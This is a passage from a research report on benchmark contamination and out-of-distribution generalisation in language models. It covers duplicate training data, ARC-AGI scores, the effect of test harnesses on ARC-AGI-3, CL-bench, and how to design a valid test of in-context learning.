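Similar texts that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic does not explain the effect of duplicates. But for MuSR, the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none contained a problem like MuSR's. The comparison therefore rules out a benefit from distantly related text but not from new problems of the same kind, and the gains on the unseen half are evidence that such problems do help.

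### A realistic dose

Ordinary training data mixes duplicates with a great deal of other material. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem were duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given problem. To apply this rate to MuSR, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on this mixture did better on the unseen mysteries than models trained on the clean examples, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and 9.9 for Qwen3-8B.

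The dose is less realistic than the calculation suggests, because the rate used comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common online, while the real corpus had no MuSR duplicates. For Olmo 3, the two runs were also level on unseen items after five passes, and more than half of the final gap came from the clean run falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are stronger evidence, since both clean runs improved and the contaminated runs improved more.

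These experiments changed the models' weights, so they do not measure in-context learning. But a few-shot score can benefit from the same kind of practice, and a filter that checks for shared strings would not detect it.

### Verbatim copies in pretraining

Exact copies of test problems in the training data can have a much narrower effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The models had to write out full solutions. Ten copies barely changed their scores, but about 100 raised them sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero.

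Recall of this kind is also fragile, especially for long solutions. If a model reproduces each token of a memorised solution with probability q, it reproduces all L tokens with probability q^L. For q = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. With 316 copies in the training data, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

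Exact copies of MuSR, by contrast, helped Olmo 3 just as much on unseen mysteries as on the copied ones. This is probably because Olmo 3 is much larger and could already solve most of them, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination and had little skill to build on. The MBPP results lie in between. Exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half, while reworded duplicates helped both halves about equally. Verbatim copies are therefore mainly a reason to distrust scores on the copied items, whereas reworded ones can inflate the score on a whole benchmark, including items that no search would flag.

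### Practice with the task and its format

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, developers may add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

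Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with five worked examples in each prompt. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared, mainly because the older ones improved so much.

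Part of what the older models lacked was practice with the multiple-choice format. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC, are normally scored by the probability a model gives to the text of each possible answer. Scored this way, the newer models had no apparent advantage. When the same questions appeared in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the newer models' lead returned. Leaked questions would not explain this difference, because the questions were the same in both formats.

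This matters for in-context learning because the MMLU and GSM8K prompts included five examples of the format, and these did not make up for the older models' lack of practice. So a low few-shot score can come from an unfamiliar format, and a high one may depend on practice that the prompt alone could not have replaced.

Another possible explanation for the newer models' lead is that they are better at learning from five examples in general, an advantage that would no longer matter after fine-tuning on 100,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated a gap of similar size by fine-tuning only some of the older models, so practice is enough to produce one. It is harder to establish whether practice caused the newer models' lead, because most of their training data are private.

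### Text that teaches in-context learning

Lampinen and colleagues say that ordinary text gives models practice in learning from context, and two studies looked for such practice in real training data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases that follow the same template in the same stretch of text. For instance, one article contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Predicting the second year is a bit like answering a query after one example.

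To find such pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2 for one small step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped with the last token x of the later phrase, given the words c before it:

α = log p(x | c; new weights) − log p(x | c; old weights)

A large α suggests that the two phrases are examples of one pattern. Chen and colleagues took the pairs with the largest α, replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. On nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, the models' few-shot accuracy above chance fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by 1.5%. After fine-tuning on the tasks, the two sets of models did about equally well, so the models trained on damaged pairs could still learn the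 tasks but were worse at learning them from a prompt.

Another version of the experiment damaged only the pairs in which the later phrase did not repeat the earlier one. Accuracy on the copying task still fell by 82%, although the text contained as much repetition as before. Practice with other patterns evidently helps a model to copy. However, Chen and colleagues started from fully trained models, and random endings actively teach a model that patterns in the text are unreliable. The experiment therefore shows that damaging these pairs can weaken in-context learning, but not that the pairs were its original source.

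In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched part of the pretraining data of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model for passages that would change its parameters in nearly the same direction as training on few-shot prompts for a set of tasks. Brief further training on fewer than 2,000 of these passages improved few-shot accuracy by up to 18 points compared with random passages, though not on every task. Accuracy without examples in the prompt mostly stayed the same, so the passages seem to have helped the model use examples.

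The passages were no closer in topic to the tasks than random text. They had more rare words, and their earlier parts helped less than usual to predict what came next. Han and colleagues suggest that such text forces a model to identify which parts of a long context matter, but they call the analysis mainly correlational. Together, the two studies support Lampinen and colleagues' view.

### Does familiarity disqualify a result?

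The case for disqualification starts from the idea that a benchmark is useful mostly for what it suggests about problems outside it. After fine-tuning on 125 mysteries, Olmo 3 scored 20 points higher on MuSR. Someone who saw only the new score might infer that the model had become much better at reasoning about long stories, but the evidence supports only an improvement on MuSR. A few-shot score has the same weakness if the model was trained on the task.

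However, all successful transfer reuses something from training. Training on other patterns made Chen and colleagues' models better at copying, and it would be odd to discount the improvement for that reason. The definition of a duplicate can also become very broad. Because it disregards wording and surface details, two puzzles that ask for the next letter in different invented alphabets are plausibly duplicates, yet Hodel and West, like Lewis and Mitchell, used invented alphabets to test for transfer. At a slightly higher level of abstraction, all few-shot prompts could count as duplicates, because "find the rule in the examples and apply it" describes every one of them.

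The word "suffices" in the definition can limit this. A model that has learned to reverse digits and to subtract still has to discover from the prompt that the task combines them. If it has also practised the whole rule on other numbers, it only has to recognise the rule. Practice on the whole rule therefore undermines a claim of OOD generalisation at the task level, while practice on the parts or the format only reduces how far the model has to generalise. What suffices also depends on the learner. ZebraLogic duplicates hardly helped Olmo 3, so a duplicate in the corpus is a reason to doubt a score, but not proof that the duplicate produced it.

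Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the more basic objection that developers may not need OOD generalisation if they can bring all common tasks into the training data. They accept this as a legitimate goal but ask developers to state it openly, and they doubt that interpolating between known cases will always be as good as handling new ones. The distinction may matter little to a user with common problems, but it matters to the laboratory because training data collected last year cannot include notation invented last month.

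### When the training data are closed

Unusually, outsiders can search Olmo 3's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the corpora of leading commercial models to contain more duplicates, because these corpora are larger and developers now often reword existing text to get more training data. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against treating Olmo 3 as especially contaminated just because its data can be inspected.

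Without access to the training data, researchers have to look for traces of exposure in a model's behaviour. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o. For 13.8% of 513 questions, a web search found a substantial part of the question together with its correct answer. Such questions could easily have been in the training data, but search results only roughly indicate what a company's corpus contains.

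In the second test, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions referred to people and things indirectly. The drop could be a sign of memorised wording, or the new versions could just be harder. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy did not fall.

In the third test, the model had to restore a hidden part of a question. Reddy M and Karmakar report that 72.5% of questions triggered signs of memorisation, but much of this comes from filling in a single missing word, which language models are trained to do with text they have never seen. Restoring an incorrect answer option word for word is better evidence of memorisation, and the models did this in 14.2% of cases on average. The results for DeepSeek-R1 look unreliable. It answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how its answers were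 read.

At best, these methods detect familiarity with a particular text. A model trained on thousands of reworded problems could pass all three tests because it would not have seen the exact wording. Outsiders can therefore sometimes find good evidence that a closed model has seen a test item, but they cannot rule out that it has seen the task.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing test questions only as the internal numbers a model computes from them, so that a model could answer the questions but not train on them. If this worked, it would keep copies of the questions out of later corpora, but developers could still train on other problems of the same kind.

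The laboratory doesn't need such protection against copies if it invented the notation after the model's training ended and has kept the notation private. It still cannot tell whether the model was trained on the same operations under other names. Only the developer has the data to check, and searching it for the laboratory's symbols would not find those operations.

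## Benchmarks built from novel tasks

Researchers can write tasks that should not be in any training data, instead of searching a model's training data for an existing task. The best-known attempt is Chollet's ARC, now called ARC-AGI, which has reached its third version. The leading models solve nearly all of its tasks, but researchers disagree about how new those tasks still were to the models.

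### How an ARC task works

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid. The solver then gets a test input and has to produce the whole output grid, with two attempts allowed. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits. Here is a made-up task, much smaller than most real ones:

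```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
5 5 0 0 0            5 0 0 5 0            0 5 0 5 5
5 5 0 0 5            0 0 5 5 5            0 5 0 5 5
0 0 0 0 5            0 0 0 0 0            0 5 0 0 5
    ↓                    ↓                    ↓
2 2 0 0 0            5 0 0 2 0                ?
2 2 0 0 5            0 0 2 2 2
0 0 0 0 5            0 0 0 0 0
```

To solve it, a solver has to notice that the 5s in each grid form two separate objects and that one of them turns into 2s. The first demonstration fits both "recolour the object on the left" and "recolour the larger object", but the second fits only the rule about size. In the test grid, the shape on the right has five cells and the line on the left has three, so the shape on the right turns into 2s. Copying the output of either demonstration would give the wrong answer, so retrieval is not enough to solve the task.

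Every task in the benchmark has its own rule, written by a person. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic, which children usually have before the age of four. The public training tasks are meant to introduce all the core concepts that the hidden tasks need. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small ARC solver, Vakde also observes that every concept in the evaluation tasks occurs in the training tasks. ARC therefore tests new combinations of familiar concepts. It resembles Lake and Baroni's held-out grammar more than the missing "four times", and success on it is not evidence that a model can learn an operation with no precedent in its training.

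ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has more complex tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. Only ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has access to the private set. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so those tasks have passed through the companies' servers and could have leaked. At least two members of the public solved each task, but the average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

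### A year of scores

The winner of the 2025 competition, a system called NVARC, solved 24% of the private set. ARC Prize (2025) reported higher scores for commercial models in December of that year, and the leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, shows how far they had risen by the following November:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2, hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | NVARC | 24.0% |
| **December 2025** | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
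| **December 2025** | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| **December 2025** | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| **October 2026** | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% |
| **November 2026** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| **November 2026** | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Several models have reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so people who doubt that language models generalise can no longer argue that the models cannot solve ARC tasks.

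Scores on the public tasks are less informative. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a system built on GPT-5.2. According to The Decoder, Poetiq noted that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private sets than on the public ones. The obvious explanation is that the public tasks were in the models' training data.

### Hidden tasks of a familiar kind

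Chollet and colleagues argue that hidden test sets no longer prevent a broader form of overfitting, although they still keep exact copies of the test tasks out of training data. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from anything they trained on if their training covered the general area well. When the public and hidden tasks are very similar, for instance because they come from the same distribution, extensive training on the public kind can raise the hidden score without any hidden task leaking. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell whether developers intend it.

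The evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. The prompt consisted of grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The code is arbitrary, so someone who knew the ten colours but not their digits would guess both correctly about once in 90 tries. This is a single excerpt, but it is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material.

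It is much weaker evidence about why the model scored well. A model can know that 3 is green without knowing that the larger object changes colour. Chollet and colleagues say that they cannot measure how much the overfitting helps. As far as anyone knows, the model had not seen the hidden tasks, each of which had its own rule. Chollet and colleagues still credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems they have not practised.

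Looking at what the training supplied helps reconcile the two positions. Practice on public ARC tasks makes the format familiar and trains a model to look for objects, symmetries and counts. The model still has to work out a hidden task's rule from its demonstrations, so public tasks do not generally count as semantic duplicates. However, developers can also generate ARC-like tasks in large numbers, and NVARC relied heavily on such synthetic data. The more of these tasks a model trains on, the more likely it is that some share a rule with a hidden task, in which case the model only has to recognise the rule. Nobody has published a comparison of training tasks with hidden tasks for the commercial models in the table, so their scores could reflect either working out rules or recognising them.

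If the public and hidden tasks come from the same distribution, a high score is evidence only of what Chollet calls local generalisation, even if the tasks are hard.

### Solving ARC without exposure

Testing a system with no prior exposure can show how much exposure matters. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a small network with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

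CompressARC treats each puzzle as data to compress, training a network to reproduce the given grids from as short a description as possible. A description that captures the puzzle's rule, such as "recolour the larger object", is shorter than a list of every cell that changes in every grid. If the network finds something like the rule, it can also fill in the missing output.

CompressARC's result can't be explained by earlier ARC tasks, web pages or stories about coloured grids, so the demonstrations and the network's design must be enough to solve about a fifth of the tasks. But the developers built symmetries into that design, such as treating all colours alike until the puzzle distinguishes them. Chollet's developer-aware definition counts such built-in knowledge against a system.

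*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) has a similar but more obvious limitation because, as with Evans's ANALOGY program, the developers supplied some of the concepts needed to solve the tasks. This self-published paper by Case and Danger describes a system that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, guided by pattern detectors for core concepts. The system solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with about 30 seconds of computation per task.

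These controls cover only part of the benchmark. CompressARC solves 4% of ARC-AGI-2, so its result doesn't show whether a model could reach 90% there without exposure. Vakde also trained a small network from scratch, but he used both the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles, withholding the test answers to the latter. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, more than twice CompressARC's share. Practice on other ARC tasks may explain some of the difference, although the two networks also have different architectures.

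### Test-time training

The three best systems in the 2025 competition all used some form of test-time adaptation, and NVARC's method builds on test-time training. In test-time training, an already trained network is trained further on the demonstrations for a new task, often with added copies in which the grids are rotated or the colours exchanged. This adjusts the network's weights to that one task before it answers the test input.

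Test-time training is not in-context learning as this report uses the term, because it changes the model's weights. It does use the same information, since everything new about the task comes from the demonstrations. Learning the task by updating weights rather than by reading a prompt also doesn't change whether the task was OOD relative to the earlier training data. But a score from test-time training is not evidence of what a model with fixed weights can do, because the two methods can generalise very differently from the same information, as Lampinen and colleagues found with their invented celebrities.

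Reasoning models instead keep their weights fixed and write long intermediate text. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Chollet and colleagues regard this text as a program in ordinary language that the model keeps revising. They class both this process and test-time training as "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution and uses feedback to improve it. In Poetiq's refinement loop, a language model writes code for the task, the system runs and checks it, and the model corrects any errors.

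ARC tasks suit such loops because a solver can check candidate rules against the demonstrations. For example, it can test the rule "recolour the object on the left" on the second demonstration and try another rule if that one fails. The laboratory could do the same with several worked examples of its notation, but with only one, many wrong readings would pass the check.

### Games without instructions

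ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 of them, all made by hand. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. A model's weights stay fixed as it plays, so this is still in-context learning, but the model has to produce its own examples by choosing which actions to try.

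The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who completed the same level. The claim that "people can solve every game" is therefore easy to misread, as with the human results on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

Early scores on the semi-private games were close to zero, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied 160 of their replays on the public games and found that the models repeatedly misidentified new games as old ones. They explained unfamiliar mechanics in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted actions testing strategies from those games. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks.

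This looks like the behaviour of the small network that Wang and colleagues trained on linear functions, which fitted a linear rule to quadratic data. The parallel is suggestive, but the evidence here is less direct. AI coding tools did the first analysis of the replays, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special run that encouraged it to describe its thinking, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its moves.

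In another failure, the examples happened to fit two rules. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleports the active character. That rule was good enough for the first level, but the next level required the player to match and push shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets.

ARC-AGI-3 is also a rough test of whether skill with grids carries over to a new format. On ARC Prize's leaderboard for autumn 2026, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. These models may have learned a lot about static grids that is of little use elsewhere, which Spiesberger and colleagues would call shallow generalisation. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and a long memory, so a model could fail them for other reasons. The pattern also doesn't hold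 at the top of the leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Argon scores 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3.

### What the harness contributes

A model plays a game through software called a harness, which sends it each new frame, passes its actions to the game and controls how much of the history stays in the prompt. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model's best score on the same semi-private games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

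The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the history, which OpenAI calls compaction. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, made far less difference than the choice of harness:

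| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness and reasoning effort set to maximum.

An earlier OpenAI experiment helps to explain why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in July, the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with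 about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

The gap matters a great deal for a study of in-context learning, because a model can only learn from what is in its context. If the harness deletes what the model worked out three moves ago, a low score may reflect the deletion. Sol's low score therefore doesn't show that the games were too far from its training data. The harness may also introduce a distribution shift of its own. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so prompts without it are in a less familiar form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar effect in older models, which lacked practice with the multiple-choice format.

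The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can learn these games from context, because retaining and condensing a history adds no information about any game. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. But the score reflects both the model and the harness. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair basis for comparing companies, and says that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

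Comparisons over time also need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

We can't tell from either harness how new the games were to Astra. The semi-private games are hidden, but the public ones have been online since the release, and a developer could build thousands of similar games for training. ARC Prize notes that the benchmark has a narrow format and that its games are deterministic, with fixed goals. The overfitting argument about grids could therefore also apply to the games, though ARC Prize has not published evidence of overfitting to the games comparable to the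 colour code.

### CL-bench: new material in the prompt

ARC minimises the knowledge a solver needs, whereas CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) supplies a large amount of new knowledge in the prompt. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which average about 10,000 tokens with their instructions. A model might have to decide a case using the laws and precedents of a fictional country, or plan a flight using the manual of a drone delivery system.

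Experts used three kinds of material to make the tasks new. They invented some of it, such as a programming language with its own syntax. They altered some, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions, so that a model relying on its training would give wrong answers. The rest is niche or recent, such as new research findings and product manuals. This last kind is the least certain to be new to a model, because obscure text can still be in a training corpus and recent text soon will be.

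To check that the tasks depend on this material, Dou and colleagues ran a context-free ablation, which means giving a model the tasks without the contexts. It solved fewer than 1% of them. With the contexts, ten models solved 17.2% on average:

| Model | All tasks | Empirical discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 18.1% | 11.7% |
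| **o3** | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| **Kimi K2** | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| **HY 2.0** | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| **Qwen 3 Max** | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| **Doubao 1.6** | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 13.2% | 8.0% |

The right-hand column shows the hardest category, in which a model has to find patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment. All ten models date from 2025. There is no human baseline, so the scores do not show how far the models are from human performance.

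An answer passes only if it meets every requirement on the task's checklist, which has 16.6 requirements on average. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would pass only 17% of such tasks. Another language model, GPT-5.1, marks the answers. Human annotators found its judgements accurate in more than 90% of a sample of 100 answers.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored relevant context, 60% to 66% misapplied it, and 33% to 46% broke a formatting instruction. In one task, a user requests an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods using a command that isn't in the drone manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but in its alternative plan it omitted the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires and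 didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines such near misses more closely. GPT-5.1, at a lower reasoning effort, met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 22.6% of the tasks. In 75.3% of the tasks it failed by a single requirement, that requirement concerned a local rule, such as a prescribed label or order of steps, rather than a fact. Most of these rules were in the context but not in the question. When Zhong and colleagues had the model list the rules before answering, then check and repair its draft, its pass rate rose to 28.1%. The model could evidently find many of the rules when asked to look for them. Low scores on CL-bench are therefore only partly evidence of trouble with new knowledge.

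### New content or a new kind of task

The context-free ablation is a useful control, but it supports less than Dou and colleagues claim. It further confirms, as they say, that models cannot solve the tasks from pretraining alone, but it does not show that the facts are absent from pretraining. If a task requires a label that only the context specifies, a model without the context will fail even if it knows every fact involved. One of the published requirements is to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as stated in a source, and a language model could easily have seen that figure in training. Because marking is all-or-nothing, the scores do not reflect such knowledge. A fairer check would count how many factual requirements a model meets without the context.

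The kind of task may be familiar even when its content is certainly new. Deciding a case under fictional laws means finding the relevant provision and applying it to the facts, and the training text of any large model contains many examples of this with real laws. Dou and colleagues accept this distinction, saying that the knowledge in CL-bench is new but the model brings the reasoning that uses it. By this report's definitions, such a task has new content and a largely familiar form, like the syllogisms about "glon" and "yomp".

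ARC-AGI, by contrast, uses content familiar to a small child, and only the rule is new. Neither benchmark settles whether a model can learn an operation that was entirely absent from its training, because ARC-AGI builds its rules from core concepts and CL-bench mostly describes its rules in ordinary technical language.

Differences within CL-bench suggest that the form of the new material affects performance. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying invented or altered regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of those that involved a new mathematical formalism. Practice with legal text or the greater difficulty of mathematics could explain the gap. The laboratory's notation belongs with the mathematical formalisms, so CL-bench's average would probably have overestimated how well these ten models could use it.

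## What a valid test requires

A laboratory has to write its own test to find out whether a model can use the laboratory's notation. Suppose the notation uses the ordinary signs + and ×, but addition comes before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The model sees a few worked examples and then has to evaluate a new expression. This test and its scores are invented for illustration.

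### State the claim and its reference distribution

A valid test starts with a claim that the results could prove wrong. "The model generalises out of distribution" is too vague because it doesn't specify a reference distribution. A testable version is "From six worked examples with up to three operators, the model infers the order of operations and applies it to expressions with up to nine operators." The reference here is the set of examples in the prompt. That the model was never trained on this convention is a separate claim that needs different evidence. Writing down the claim in advance stops researchers from testing longer expressions and then reporting success as evidence that the model learned a new rule.

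The taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues, known as GenBench, is a useful checklist at this stage. It has five axes, and researchers can record their choices on an "evaluation card" in their paper:

| Axis | Options | The invented test |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Practical |
| **Type of generalisation** | Compositional, structural, robustness, or across tasks, languages or domains | Across tasks |
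| **Type of shift** | Covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple | Label shift, since the same expression has a new right answer |
| **Source of shift** | Natural, split natural data, one part generated, fully generated | Generated test items, natural training text |
| **Locus of shift** | Train–test, finetune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple | Pretrain–test |

If nobody checks the training text, the entry for the type of shift should be "assumed". The motivation determines which items are suitable. Hupkes and colleagues found in their review that over a fifth of practically motivated experiments used artificially split or fully generated data, and they question how much such results reveal about practical use. The laboratory should therefore take its items from expressions its staff actually write.

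The card has no separate place to record a difference between the examples in a prompt and the query, because its loci are pairs of stages, such as pretraining and testing. A tester studying in-context learning has to add that shift by hand.

### Say what changes and what stays fixed

A lower score on the new notation means little if the new items also differ in some other way. Ordinary arithmetic looks like the natural comparison, but it is too easy. Under the ordinary convention, 2 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 + 7 is 51. Under the laboratory's convention it is 5 × 9 × 13 = 585, which takes harder multiplication. A better comparison writes the same calculation with brackets:

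```
Notation:   3 + 5 × 2 → 16
Brackets:   (3 + 5) × 2 → 16
```

Both versions now have the same numbers, arithmetic and answer, but only one requires the model to get the order of operations from the examples. The brackets also make the expression slightly longer, which the tester should report.

### Check that the context determines the answer

One example isn't enough to identify the convention. These are the values of two short expressions under four candidate rules:

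| Rule | 2 + 3 × 4 | 2 × 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiply first** | 14 | 10 |
| **Left to right** | 20 | 10 |
| **Right to left** | 14 | 14 |
| **Add first** | 20 | 14 |

A prompt with only 2 + 3 × 4 → 20 also fits a left-to-right rule. Of the four rules, only "add first" fits both expressions. A fifth rule, "do the first addition, then go left to right", also fits both, but it gives 25 for 2 + 3 × 4 + 5, while the intended answer is 45. The prompt therefore needs an example with two additions before the tester can fairly ask about long expressions. The tester should also leave out 0 and 1, because 2 + 3 × 1 is 5 whichever operation comes first.

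No finite set of examples excludes every conceivable rule. The tester can only list the plausible ones, write a program for each, and make sure that the programs give different answers to the queries. Without these steps, the tester would count a model that infers a reasonable but unintended rule as having failed to generalise.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar error. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. If 6.5% of the keys were wrong in the altered version alone, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 75% on that version, and the difference would look like a failure to generalise.

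Islam and colleagues generated questions with one language model and used another to check that each question was solvable without the source text and had exactly one correct answer. Human experts then solved a sample, taking about 24 minutes per problem, and found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions. They also inspected questions that the strongest models had answered "wrongly", since sometimes the answer key is wrong instead. The laboratory could do the same with its hardest expressions.

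### Vary the distance in steps

The examples have up to three operators. If the queries have three, five, seven and nine, the tester can see where accuracy starts to fall. With nine-operator queries alone, the tester would learn only whether the model passes at that length. Longer expressions also need more arithmetic, so the queries at each length need a bracketed version for comparison. If accuracy falls by 20 points on both versions between three and nine operators, the loss probably comes from length.

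A larger number of operators is at least a measurable difference, but researchers often call a test set OOD because it belongs to a different category, without checking how far it is from the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, found that such labels can be badly misleading. They trained models to predict properties of materials, mainly formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In each of more than 700 tasks, they withheld one group of materials, such as all compounds containing magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry, and tested the models on that group.

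Most of these tests were easy. When Li and colleagues withheld one element at a time from the Materials Project database, a graph neural network accounted for over 95% of the variation in formation energy in 85% of the tasks. Boosted trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%.

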